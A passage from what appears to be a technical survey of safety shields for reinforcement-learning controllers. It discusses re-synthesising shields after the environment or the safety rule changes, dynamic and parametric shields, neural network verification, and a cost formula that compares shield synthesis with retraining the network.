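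*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes a way to repair a network and its certificate using data from the running system. A monitor issues a warning whenever the system breaks the safety property or one of the certificate's defining conditions, and the method turns these warnings into extra training data for both the network and the certificate. Its prototype repaired networks from a leading learning-based control method.

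A shield's log could provide similar data. For each intervention, it records a state, a rejected action and a safe replacement, and developers could train the network to propose the replacement itself. Doing this too widely is risky because the replacements come from a simple fallback controller that performs the task less well. A network that copied this controller in many states would become slower but not much safer, since the shield already prevents the violations. Nobody appears to have measured how much such repairs reduce a shield's interventions.

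Training with another random seed may be simpler than any repair. The intervention rate in Particle World varied by a factor of two between seeds, so developers who train several networks can choose one that performs well and rarely needs the shield.

### A procedure for each retraining

The engineer can take the cheapest steps first and stop as soon as the result is good enough:

1. Confirm that the dynamics model, the action limits, the time step, the initial states and the safety rule are the same as before. Measure the new network's slowest step too, because a larger network may respond later than the model assumes. If anything differs, stop, because the old proof may not apply.
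2. Suspend every part of the shield that fails the dependence check. For Aegis, set λ to zero. For verification-guided shielding, leave the shield on everywhere. A certificate about the network itself has no safe setting to fall back on, so the old network must stay in service until the new one has a certificate.
3. Refit the suspended parts. If no threshold passes without a violation, or the verification does not finish, keep the safe setting from step 2 or return to the old network.
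4. Rerun the tests from the same initial states and with the same disturbances as for the old network. If a violation occurs behind a shield whose proof covers every network, stop and look for an error in the model, the code or the proof. A new shield from the same model would probably share the error.
5. Compare task performance and interventions with those of the old network. If the machine still does its job well enough, keep the shield, even if it intervenes more often.
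6. If performance has suffered, find out whether the interventions are necessary. If most of them are, train the network further under the shield, repair it or try another seed, and return to step 1 with the result.
7. If most of them are unnecessary, extend or rebuild the shield, with a time limit fixed in advance. Use the new shield only if its proof is complete and the tests in step 4 show an improvement. Otherwise keep the old one, which is still safe.

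For the comparison in step 5, counting runs with at least one intervention is better than counting individual interventions, which often come in long series. Suppose the shield intervened in 50 of 1,000 runs with the old network and in 80 of 1,000 with the new one. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 11, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 30 but could easily produce a gap of 10.

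Replacing the shield in step 7 while the machine is running requires some care, because the machine's current state may lie outside the new invariant. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues face a similar problem with a robot whose safety limits change as it discovers obstacles. They keep the old shield in use until they have a new one that covers the robot's current state. Adding a branch to a VRL shield avoids the problem, because the shield still contains the whole old invariant.

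## When the environment or the safety rule changes

A shield's safety proof depends on the equations of motion and the list of unsafe states. Retraining the network changes neither, but a heavier load or a worn brake changes the equations, and a new obstacle adds unsafe states. In either case, the old proof may no longer hold.

For a VRL shield, an engineer can tell which part of the proof a change could break, because the certificate has separate conditions for the unsafe states, the initial states and the dynamics. A stricter limit affects only the condition on unsafe states and does not always break it. In the Duffing oscillator, position and velocity both had to stay within 5. If the position limit falls to 3, both printed certificates are still above 260 at every newly unsafe state, so the old shield remains safe. If the velocity limit falls to 3.5 instead, the state x = −1, y = 3.6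 becomes unsafe, but E₁ is about −119 there, so the old shield would let the network enter it. Relaxing a limit never breaks the proof, but it leaves the old shield stricter than necessary.

A change in the dynamics affects both the third condition and the shield's prediction of the next state. If the car approaching the wall loses half its braking strength, its highest safe speed at distance 8 falls from 4 to about 2.8, but the old shield still allows a speed of 4.

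Rechecking the old certificate against the new equations and limits is therefore worth trying before a new synthesis. It is a smaller problem, because the engineer already has E and the fallback program, and the solver has to find only the multipliers. Similarly, when a grid shield's rule becomes stricter, the engineer can restart the fixed-point procedure from the old trusted set W, minus the cells that have become unsafe. This gives the same result as a full run, because a stricter rule can only shrink W.

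### VRL in changed environments

Zhu and colleagues synthesised new shields for five changed environments without retraining the network. They first tightened the pendulum's limits on angle and angular velocity from 90 to 30, as a Segway-style transporter might require. The old invariant contained states that the new rule forbids, so they synthesised a new program and a new invariant. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone failed 41 times. The new shield prevented every failure and intervened 414 times in five million steps. Under the 90° rule, the old shield had never intervened. Zhu and colleagues do not report how long this synthesis took.

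They do give times for the other four cases, which used larger networks with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons:

| Change | Failures without shield | Interventions | Re-synthesis time | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 8 | 239 s | 2.91% |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s | 8.11% |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s | 6.53% |
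| Self-driving car: added obstacle | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s | 8.42% |

The new shields also prevented all of these failures, and each has a single branch. The times appear to be for a complete synthesis. Zhu and colleagues write that their design can produce new shields from existing ones, but the procedure they describe fits a new program to the network without reusing the old program.

Zhu and colleagues do not say how long the first synthesis took for these larger networks in their original environments, so it is unclear whether a small change makes synthesis any quicker. They also do not test the old shields in the new environments. With the longer pole, the network failed only three times, and the old cart-pole shield might have prevented those failures too, though without a proof of safety.

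In the obstacle case, the shield intervened more than 500 times for each failure the network had without it. The network was trained without the obstacle, so it probably kept steering towards it. A shield can make an outdated network safe but cannot teach it a new route, so the car may have avoided the obstacle without ever getting past it. The paper doesn't show whether it got past, because it gives no performance figures for the changed environments.

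Somebody also has to notice and measure the change, because the equations for each new shield must include the new mass or length. Synthesis then takes another four to ten minutes, during which the machine has no proved shield. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that can stand idle, but not for a vehicle that discovers an obstacle while moving.

### One shield for each rule

Corsi and colleagues designed dynamic shields to avoid most of this wait when only the safety rule changes. The engineer lists in advance all the rules that might apply, each as a set of states in which the system must stay. At run time, any combination of them may apply. With n rules there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is usually too many to prepare for individually, so the method computes one maximally permissive shield for each rule and combines the relevant ones when needed:

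1. In every state, keep only the actions that all the relevant shields permit.
2. Remove every state that has no action left. Then remove every action that could lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because rules that are harmless separately can create a dead end together. Suppose a robot that cannot stop is approaching a fork. One rule bars the left branch and another bars the right. Each shield alone lets the robot approach, because one branch is still open. When both rules apply, the robot has no permitted action at the fork, so the procedure removes the fork and then every state from which the robot cannot avoid reaching it.

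Corsi and colleagues prove that the combined shield permits exactly the same actions as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid. Any controller that obeys both rules together also obeys each one separately, so it uses only actions that both shields permit. The first step therefore discards only transitions that no safe controller could use. It discards a great many of these, which makes each pass of the second step faster and may also reduce the number of passes.

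They tested the method on a simulated robot that can see obstacles only within a square around it, reaching one unit in each direction. They treated every grid cell in the square as a possible obstacle, which gives 400 rules on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. Whatever obstacles the robot sees, some combination of these rules covers them. Computing every combination in advance would have required 2⁴⁰⁰ shields. The preparation took the following times on a personal computer:

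| Cell width | Finding the reachable cells | Computing the shields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min | 3 min 12 s |
| 0.08 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s | 7 min 15 s |
| 0.06 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s | 19 min |

The team then tried 70 random navigation problems on each grid. Updating the shield took, on average, between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per time step. This was up to five times faster than recomputing the shield from scratch, and the speedup was greater on finer grids.

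Even so, these updates may be too slow for the simulated robot. Its time step is 0.1 seconds, so a one-second update would span ten steps, during which the robot would need some other protection.

### Handing over from one shield to the next

A new shield is useful only if its trusted set contains the machine's current state. The vehicle approaching a wall, for example, needs at least three free cells to stop from speed 3. If it can see only two cells ahead, an obstacle just beyond them could make a crash unavoidable before any new shield is ready. The old shield must therefore have kept the vehicle slow enough to stop within the cells it can see.

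Corsi and colleagues ensure this by treating everything outside the visible square as unsafe. With two visible free cells, this would limit the vehicle to speed 2. More generally, the current shield guarantees that the robot can stay forever inside an area it has already seen.

At each time step, the method computes a new shield for the square around the robot's new position. If the new shield covers the robot's state, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old shield and its square stay in use. For example, suppose the robot needs most of the square to turn around. It moves forward, and an obstacle comes into view that leaves too little room to turn within the new square. The new shield then has no safe action, but the robot can still turn inside the old square, which is known to be clear.

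A short induction proves the handover safe. After every step, either the new shield covers the robot's state or the old one still does, so the robot always has a permitted action. The proof assumes that the first shield covers the starting state and that obstacles never move. If an obstacle could enter the old square, falling back on the old shield would no longer be safe.

If an update is slow, the old shield could, by the same argument, protect the robot while the computer prepares the new one, although Corsi and colleagues do not test this. The robot moves in the meantime, so the check before the handover would have to use its state at the end of the update, not the beginning.

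The shield makes the robot move cautiously, and in some simulations the robot got stuck. Corsi and colleagues describe this as a known problem with shields and leave it for future work.

Dynamic shields handle any combination of the listed rules. Adding a new rule is quick if the dynamics are unchanged, because the engineer can reuse the list of reachable cells and compute only one more shield. On the coarsest grid, the 400 shields took about 0.15 seconds each on average. If the dynamics, the action limits or the disturbance bound change, the engineer must repeat the whole preparation.

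### One proof for a family of models

Many changes in the dynamics only alter the value of a parameter already in the equations, such as a mass or a braking strength. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, leave such parameters unknown and prove the shield safe for every value within stated bounds. The bounds start wide, and the shield tightens them as measurements come in.

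One of their examples is a train that must stop before the end of the track section assigned to it. Write d for the distance to that point and v for the train's speed. The network commands an acceleration u between −B and A, where B is the strongest braking it can command, but the train's actual acceleration is

a = ku + c

with unknown constants k and c. Worn brakes might make k smaller than 1, for instance, and a steady downhill slope might make c positive. The shield knows only that k lies between k_min and k_max and that c is at most c_max. Under full braking, the train therefore slows at a rate of at least

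b = k_min · B − c_max

As long as b is positive, the train can stop in time if v²/(2b) ≤ d. This inequality is the invariant, and it has the same form as the one for the car approaching a wall.

The shield makes a new decision at least every T seconds. It accepts a command to accelerate only if the train could carry it out for T seconds in the worst case and still stop in time:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b ≤ d, where a = k_max · u + c_max

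Otherwise it can apply full braking, which keeps the train inside the invariant.

Suppose B is 1 metre per second squared, T is one second and the train travels at 20 metres per second. The initial bounds put k between 0.5 and 1.2 and c at no more than 0.1, so b is 0.4 and the train needs 500 metres to stop. The shield accepts the command u = 0.5 only if the end of the section is at least 556 metres away. Measurements later narrow the range of k to between 0.9 and 1.1. This raises b to 0.8 and shortens the stopping distance to 250 metres, and the shield now accepts the same command at 287 metres or more. No new proof is needed, because the existing one treats the bounds as variables. It requires that tighter bounds never make a permitted state forbidden, and here they cannot, because b can only increase.

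The printed version of this shield seems to mishandle gentle braking. It uses k_max for braking commands too, which overstates their effect. In the example with wide bounds, suppose the train is exactly 500 metres from the end and the network commands u = −0.5. The printed check uses a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared and accepts the command. If k is really 0.5 and c is 0.1, the train slows at only 0.15 metres per second squared, and after one second it may need about 12 metres more than it has left. Using k_min for braking commands fixes the problem. The paper's experiments use other shields, so they are unaffected.

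### Learning the bounds without losing the guarantee

To estimate k, the shield can compare the train's measured acceleration under two different commands. The difference in acceleration, divided by the difference in command, gives k plus sensor noise. Suppose the noise in each measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two commands differ by 1. If the shield accepts a one in ten million chance of error, a single pair of measurements leaves a margin of about 0.74, which is too wide to be much use. Averaging 100 independent pairs reduces the margin to about 0.07.

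Every estimate of this kind uses part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineer is willing to accept. Once the budget runs out, the shield keeps using its last bounds. If the environment fits the model, the system therefore stays safe for the whole run with a probability of at least one minus the budget.

The choice of which measurements to average must not depend on their values, because a network that could ignore unfavourable measurements might obtain a bound that is too optimistic. Reusing a measurement at a later time step could have the same effect, because earlier measurements may have influenced where the system went next, so the shield must not do this either. Within these restrictions, a second learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, and its mistakes can waste the budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee.

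Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with one that keeps its initial bounds and with a network that has no shield. The last three columns give the average total reward after training:

| Task | Crashes in training without shield | No shield | Fixed bounds | Adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, accurate sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
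| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any task, during or after training. Fixed bounds greatly reduced performance, and adaptive bounds recovered more than half of the loss in every case. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, but the gaps between fixed and adaptive bounds are much larger than the variation between runs. The shields added less than 15% to training time.

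The safety rule can also depend on something unknown. In the bridge task, the robot must not enter the river except at the bridge, but it does not know where the bridge is. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until the bridge came into view. With fixed bounds, it never learned to cross.

Finding the proofs takes human work. The four case studies required 32 proofs, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user can complete each of the other five in less than an hour. An engineer could treat the pendulum's mass and length as unknowns in the same way. A single proof, if someone could find it, would then cover both altered pendulums in VRL's experiments.

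The method handles uncertainty about a fixed value better than a value that changes. The bounds on k only tighten, so if the brakes wear during a journey and k falls below k_min, the shield relies on a false bound. An engineer who expects such a change has to reset the bounds to their initial width, as Feng and colleagues do at the start of each run when they vary the environment. Resetting them mid-journey brings back the handover problem. At 20 metres per second with 300 metres left, the train in the example is safe under the tight bounds but outside the invariant for the wide ones. A reset is always possible when the train is stationary.

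A proof can also allow for a limited rate of change. On tracks with varying slopes, Feng and colleagues assume a maximum change in the slope's effect per metre. Each measurement then gives a bound that loosens as the train moves away from the measured point. Something similar might work for slow brake wear, but a sudden fault would invalidate the bound. A force missing from the equations requires a new model and a new proof.

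### Repairing a broken assumption

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that rewrites its own specification when the environment breaks an assumption that its designers had not treated as uncertain. The specification lists logical assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the shield must keep as long as those assumptions hold. Both are written in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis takes polynomial time.

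They illustrate the method with a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, to prevent flooding, and must be off after a sensor detects methane, to prevent an explosion. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the original shield has no valid action. The repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A monitor detects that an assumption has failed, and the system pauses the network's normal operation.
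2. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what the monitor observed. In the mine, it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether a shield can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it produces the new shield.
4. If not, the tool works out how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees. In the mine, the pump now has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. The tool then synthesises a shield for the revised specification.

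In tests where high water and methane could occur together, the repaired shield obeyed the revised rules in every run. A fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees wherever possible, and let the network's action through otherwise, failed in every run. Georgescu and colleagues also tested a submarine game in which the player must surface before running out of oxygen. They trained the network with oxygen falling by one unit per time step, then made it fall twice as fast from a certain level. The repair kept the oxygen rule but dropped the obligation to reach divers at two of the depths. The submarine never ran out of oxygen with the repaired shield, but it did in almost every run with shields based on the old assumption.

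The soundness proof shows that a shield can keep the revised guarantees, but not that those guarantees are good enough. In the mine, the program could also have resolved the contradiction by allowing the pump to run in methane. Georgescu and colleagues avoid this by treating an explosion as the worse danger, a judgement that a person has to make beforehand. For safety-critical use, an engineer would want to mark some guarantees that the program may never weaken.

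Each repair weakens the assumptions and guarantees or leaves them unchanged, so the shield does not return to the stricter rules if the environment goes back to normal.

This method saves the engineer from rewriting the specification, but it still synthesises a complete new shield after each repair. Georgescu and colleagues warn that the loop between the learning program and the synthesis tool can become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs, but they do not say how long their repairs took. Pausing is easy in a simulation, but a moving vehicle may have no safe way to do it. The monitor also reacts only after an assumption has failed, which may be too late to keep the original guarantees.

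The specification must describe the world with a finite number of discrete variables. This suits a pump that is on or off, but a pendulum moves continuously and would first need a grid or some other finite model.

### Shields learned from data

An engineer may know what can happen after each action without knowing how likely each outcome is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the network trains and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. Some of their estimates are intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the permitted risk is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The cautious shield is safer, but it may prevent the network from collecting the data that would narrow the interval.

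These guarantees are probabilistic. As with TempestPy's shields, the limit applies to each decision rather than to a whole run, and if no action meets it, the shield allows the actions closest to the safest one.

The method can make up for missing knowledge of the environment, but it also assumes that the environment stays the same. If the probabilities changed, data from before the change would bias the estimates, and the engineer would probably have to discard that data and start again.

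### Which changes still need a new shield

An ordinary VRL or grid shield needs full re-synthesis after any of the changes below, unless the old proof survives a recheck. For an Aegis shield, the engineer has to recompute the admissible set after a change of rule, and must first estimate a new linear model if the dynamics have changed. Both cases require new simulations to set the threshold. The methods designed for change divide up as follows:

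| Change | Dynamic shield | Parametric proof | Specification repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new combination of listed rules | Online update | New proof, unless the rule contains an unknown that covers it | New specification and full re-synthesis |
| A rule that nobody listed | One more shield, then an online update | New proof, with the same exception | New specification and full re-synthesis |
| A new mass, length or braking strength | Full re-synthesis of all the shields | Covered within the initial bounds, after a reset | Automatic re-synthesis if it breaks a stated assumption |
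| A gradual change during a run | Full re-synthesis of all the shields | Covered only if the proof limits the rate of change | Automatic re-synthesis after the first violation |
| A physical effect missing from the equations | Full re-synthesis with a new model | New model and new proof | Automatic re-synthesis if the discrete variables reveal it |

The choice therefore depends on what the engineer can predict. A dynamic shield suits a warehouse robot whose dynamics are well understood but whose surroundings vary. A parametric proof suits a train whose load and brakes vary within known limits. In principle, these methods can also be combined. For example, Corsi and colleagues' disturbance bound could be wide enough to cover a small change in the robot's mass, though this would make the shield more restrictive.

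Of the methods in the table, only specification repair includes a monitor for broken assumptions. For the others, the engineer has to add one, such as a model monitor from ModelPlex.

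## Comparing the cost with retraining the network

Renewing a shield takes computing time that an engineer could spend on retraining the network instead. Zhu and colleagues give both times for their 15 systems. Training took 997 seconds on average and VRL synthesis took 381, or 38% as long. The average hides a wide spread:

| System | Training | Synthesis | Synthesis as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
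| Suspension | 960 s | 41 s | 4% |
| Quadcopter | 990 s | 67 s | 7% |
| Self-driving car | 990 s | 185 s | 19% |
| Four-car platoon | 1,160 s | 609 s | 53% |
| Cart-pole | 990 s | 998 s | 101% |
| Eight-car platoon | 1,165 s | 1,217 s | 104% |
| Pendulum, 23° rule | 962 s | 1,107 s | 115% |

Synthesis took longer than training for the cart-pole, the eight-car platoon and the pendulum, but in the median system it took only 17% as long. Training times all lie between 895 and 1,165 seconds, so the ratio depends mostly on how hard the shield was to synthesise. Such similar times across different systems suggest that every network was trained for a fixed number of steps. If so, some networks may have been good enough well before training stopped, in which case the ratio understates how long synthesis takes relative to the training needed.

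### New shields for changed environments

Shields compare most favourably with retraining in the experiments with changed environments. Synthesis there took 239 to 581 seconds, while the larger networks had needed at least 1,500 seconds of training. Each new shield therefore took at most 16% to 39% as long as training such a network. Zhu and colleagues conclude that synthesising a new shield takes substantially less time than training a new network. They add that training from scratch often means adjusting the training parameters or even the network's structure.

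However, 1,500 seconds is how long the networks took to train in their original environments. Nobody retrained them for the longer pole or the heavier pendulum, so the paper argues against retraining without measuring how long it would take. The result also depends on the choice of network, since the same four synthesis times would be between 24% and 60% of the training times of the smaller networks in the main experiment.

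An engineer would also rarely retrain a network from scratch after a small change. Fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights, may need far fewer steps. In *MuJoCo Playground*, for example, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground and then fine-tune the same network for rough terrain. If fine-tuning one of VRL's larger networks took a quarter of the original 1,500 seconds, it would finish sooner than three of the four new shields.

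Even an accurate time for fine-tuning would not be directly comparable with the time for re-synthesis. Retraining can improve how the network does its task but does not prove it safe, while re-synthesis produces a proof without changing the network. If a change in the environment has invalidated the old proof, an engineer who retrains the network and needs a new proof must also either synthesise a new shield or prove the retrained network safe on its own. If the engineer does the latter, a fair comparison has to add the time for that proof to the retraining time.

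### Verifying the new network

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2019. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading one works. The engineer supplies the dynamics model, the network and a candidate certificate, and writes the condition to prove as F(x) > 0 for every state x in a box. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

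1. It searches for a state that breaks the condition, and stops if it finds one.
2. It replaces each nonlinear operation in F with straight lines that bound it from above and below. Together these give a linear lower bound on F, whose minimum over the box is easy to calculate.
3. If the minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier cuts the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

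Suppose the verifier has to prove that x² − x + 0.3 is positive for all x between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. Using lines that touch the curve x² at the two ends of the interval, the best lower bound is −0.2, which is too low to prove the claim. The verifier then cuts the interval at 0.5. The line x − 0.25 touches the curve there and lies below it everywhere else, so the lower bound is 0.05 in both halves and the proof is complete.

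A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can grow enormously as state variables are added. If the time limit expires before the check finishes, the engineer has neither a proof nor a counterexample.

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues give training and verification times for the same networks in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). They use the verifier's bounds during training to make the network easy to verify, and they start the final proof from the boxes saved during training. The last column below is calculated from the size of the region they verified and the size of the box they considered.

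| System | State variables | Training | Verification | Verification without saved boxes | Share of the box covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 12.4 s | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 11 min | 2.2 s | 12.0 s | 79% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 48.7 min | 2.7 s | 68 s | 8% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.5 h | 49 s | 144 s | 1% |
| Planar quadrotor, incomplete measurements | 8 | 2 h | 0.8 h | More than 12 h | 0.1% |

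The proof for the first pendulum needed 12 boxes, and the proof for the last quadrotor needed 2.7 billion.

These stability proofs show that the system settles at its target from every state in the region and never leaves the region on the way. If the region contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, it is also an inductive invariant, so the result can serve as a safety proof of the kind VRL provides. But the training only encourages a large region and does not ensure that it covers a given set of initial states. The regions are less restrictive than their small percentages suggest, because 1% of a six-dimensional box has the same volume as a box with sides 46% as long. An engineer whose initial states fill more of the box than the region does would still have no proof for some of them.

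*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses the same verifier but treats time as continuous, which makes the condition harder to bound. Verifying a pendulum controller took less than four seconds, compared with 1,480 to 1,709 seconds using dReal, an older solver. The cart-pole took about 21 hours and a six-variable quadrotor took 58 hours. The quadrotor proof shows only that the system never leaves a small region. For a twelve-variable quadrotor, the paper relies on a million simulated runs instead of a proof.

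The cart-pole verification times in the two papers, 2.7 seconds and 21 hours, differ by a factor of about 28,000. The 21-hour proof covers a region more than 200 times as large, and the networks and the treatment of time also differ. A typical time for verifying a cart-pole controller is therefore misleading unless it comes with a description of what the proof covers.

Verification also depends heavily on the training procedure. *Two-Stage Learning* compares its full procedure for the cart-pole with three reduced versions. The proof succeeded for every controller from the full procedure and for none of the others. One reduced version produced controllers that settled correctly in every sampled run, yet a search found states that violated the conditions for the proof. The fault may lie in the certificates rather than the controllers, because the training produces both together. Either way,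 passing simulation tests is weak evidence that a proof will succeed. A network retrained only for reward has no certificate, so somebody would have to find one before attempting the proof.

Failed attempts add to the training time. In the same paper, five runs of an earlier version of the certified training method produced only one verified cart-pole controller. At a success rate of p, developers would need 1/p attempts on average, so a rate of one in five would turn the 49 minutes of training into about four hours. Five runs are too few to estimate p well, and the current version may succeed more often. *Certified Training* notes that verification may still fail after training, in which case developers can train further and try again.

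Shi and colleagues, who developed Aegis, write that synthesising a shield generally takes less computation than verifying a network. For a pendulum network trained to be verifiable, verification takes only seconds, so their claim no longer holds for that step alone. It may still hold if the special training is counted, and it is more likely to hold for larger systems. VRL needed about 20 minutes for a platoon with 16 state variables, which is more variables than any system in these two verification studies has.

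An engineer who already has a VRL shield could also try to verify the new network with the old invariant φ. The verifier would have to prove that the new network's action leads from every state in φ to a state in φ. If the proof succeeds, the shield will never intervene, and the machine is safe without it as long as the model is correct. If the proof fails, the engineer keeps the shield and has lost only the time spent on the attempt. This could work only for networks that never trigger the shield. In VRL's tests, the networks for seven of the 15 systems never triggered it, but nobody appears to have tried to verify them this way.

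### How much faster training has become

Training on small tasks has become much faster since 2019. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023), in *RLtools*, trained a controller for a standard pendulum task on a laptop in 0.54 seconds with one algorithm and 2.59 seconds with another. Their software compiles the simulator and the learning algorithm into a single program. Zakka and colleagues instead run thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics card. Training still takes hours in other recent work, such as *MINT* (2026), a paper on learning from stored experience. Training on a physical machine, as in the *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024), cannot go faster than real time.

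| Task | Hardware | Training time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Laptop | 0.54 to 2.59 s | Eschmann and colleagues |
| Most tasks in a suite that includes cart-pole | One graphics card | Under 10 min | Zakka and colleagues |
| Four-legged robot on flat ground | Two RTX 4090 cards | Under 5 min | Zakka and colleagues |
| Two-legged robots on flat ground | Two RTX 4090 cards | Under 15 to 30 min | Zakka and colleagues |
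| Robot hand turning a cube | One RTX 4090 card | 35 min | Zakka and colleagues |
| Robot hand turning a cube | Eight H100 cards | 11 min | Zakka and colleagues |
| Simulated robot benchmarks, a million steps | One graphics card | About 6 h | *MINT* |
| Laboratory pendulum | The physical machine | 30 min | *Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* |

For the pendulum, these times reverse the result that VRL's averages suggest. In 2019, synthesis took 15% longer than training. On the server that Shi and colleagues used in 2025, VRL took 439 seconds for a similar pendulum and Aegis took 85, about 170 and 33 times as long as the slower of the two laptop training runs. The tasks are not identical, and the laptop network has 64 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, compared with 240 and 200 in VRL's pendulum network. But the gap is so large that VRL and Aegis would still be slower than training if the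 tasks and networks matched.

For the cart-pole, synthesising a shield is not clearly faster or slower than retraining the network. VRL took 395 to 503 seconds and Aegis 118 to 222 seconds on the same server, while training probably takes less than ten minutes on a graphics card. The grid shield took only half a second, but it enforces a weaker rule and has no proof.

Training a network to control a complex robot takes minutes to hours, but this cannot yet be compared with the time needed to synthesise a shield, because no times have been published for using any of the synthesis methods considered here on a walking robot or a robot hand. The comparison depends on the method and the system, so neither the 38% figure from 2019 nor the fast pendulum example is a safe guide to a new project.

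The speed of training on a given task varies widely. The fastest pendulum run covered 300,000 simulated steps in 0.54 seconds, or more than half a million steps per second. The runs in *MINT* covered about 46 per second, but they solve harder tasks and use algorithms that usually update the network far more often for each simulated step. *MINT* also trains five networks for each setting, with different random seeds. A developer who does the same to choose the best network should multiply the training time by five.

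### A cost formula

A project that retrains its network repeatedly needs a total cost, not a single ratio. It can be written as

C = M + (1 + r)S + k(T + Q) + (k − r)R

where

- M is the labour of building the dynamics model and stating the safety rule precisely
- S is the cost of one full synthesis
- T is the cost of one retraining
- Q is the cost of testing the system after each retraining
- R is the cost of refitting any part of the shield that depends on the network
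- k is the number of retrainings
- r is the number of retrainings after which the engineer rebuilds the whole shield.

The formula leaves out the first network and its tests, which every plan shares. It also assumes that the environment and the safety rule stay the same.

For the pendulum under the 23° rule, S is 1,107 seconds and T is 962 seconds. R is zero because VRL's proof covers any network. This example assumes ten retrainings and leaves out M and Q for now. If the engineer keeps the original shield, r is 0 and synthesis takes 1,107 seconds. If the engineer rebuilds the shield after every retraining, r is 10 and the eleven syntheses take 12,177 seconds. The ten retrainings take 9,620 seconds either way. The total is therefore 10,727 seconds (about three hours) with one reused shield and 21,797 seconds (about six hours) with a new one each time.

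The example assumes that each retraining takes as long as the first training and each rebuild as long as the first synthesis. Fine-tuning would reduce T, and starting the search from the old program's coefficients might reduce S, but nobody has measured either reduction for this system.

### Which inputs change the decision

Rebuilding the shield after every retraining adds k × S to the total when R is zero. Whether this matters depends on how large the other costs are. The table changes one part of the pendulum example at a time, except in the second row, which uses the recent times for both training and VRL synthesis.

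| Case, with ten retrainings | One reused shield | A new shield each time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original times from 2019 | 10,727 s | 21,797 s | 103% |
| Training in 2.59 s, synthesis in 439 s | 465 s | 4,855 s | 944% |
| Training in 6 h | 217,107 s | 228,177 s | 5% |
| An extra hour of an engineer's time per retraining | 46,727 s | 57,797 s | 24% |
| Tests on the physical machine | 510,727 s | 521,797 s | 2% |

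When training is fast, synthesis takes nearly all of the time, so reusing the shield saves about 90% of the total. This matters most to a developer who retrains many times a day, because waiting seven minutes after each three-second training run would make quick experiments impossible. When training is slow, rebuilding the shield adds little time, so the engineer can decide whether to rebuild based on what the new shield would improve.

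Testing can take longer than either retraining the network or renewing the shield. The usual test of 1,000 runs covers 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, of operation. A simulator running at the speed of the fastest pendulum training would finish the test in about nine seconds, although a larger network would take longer. On a physical machine, the test takes the full 14 hours plus the time to reset the machine between runs. This testing is still needed if the shield is kept.

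The engineer's time is easy to overlook because papers rarely report it. Zakka and colleagues note that people have to design the reward by hand and often need several attempts. They value fast training mainly because it shortens this cycle. They needed almost eight weeks to get controllers working on six kinds of robot, though most training runs took less than half an hour. This suggests that k may be large and hard to predict.

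The modelling labour M matters less to the choice between reusing and rebuilding a shield, because both need the same model. It does affect the choice of whether to have a shield at all, but only part of M is extra work, since training in simulation and verifying a network also require a model of the machine. The extra work is mainly bounding the disturbances, stating the safety rule and putting the equations into a form the synthesis tool accepts.

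A shield that is quick to synthesise can take more time overall if it must be refitted after each retraining. Aegis synthesised its pendulum shield in 85 seconds, compared with VRL's 439 on the same server, but it needs a new threshold for each network. If the refit time R equalled the full 85 seconds of synthesis, Aegis's total time would exceed VRL's at the fifth retraining. If R were half that, it would do so at the ninth. For verification-guided shielding, R is the 1.5 to 2.4 hours needed to compute a new map of where the shield can switch off.

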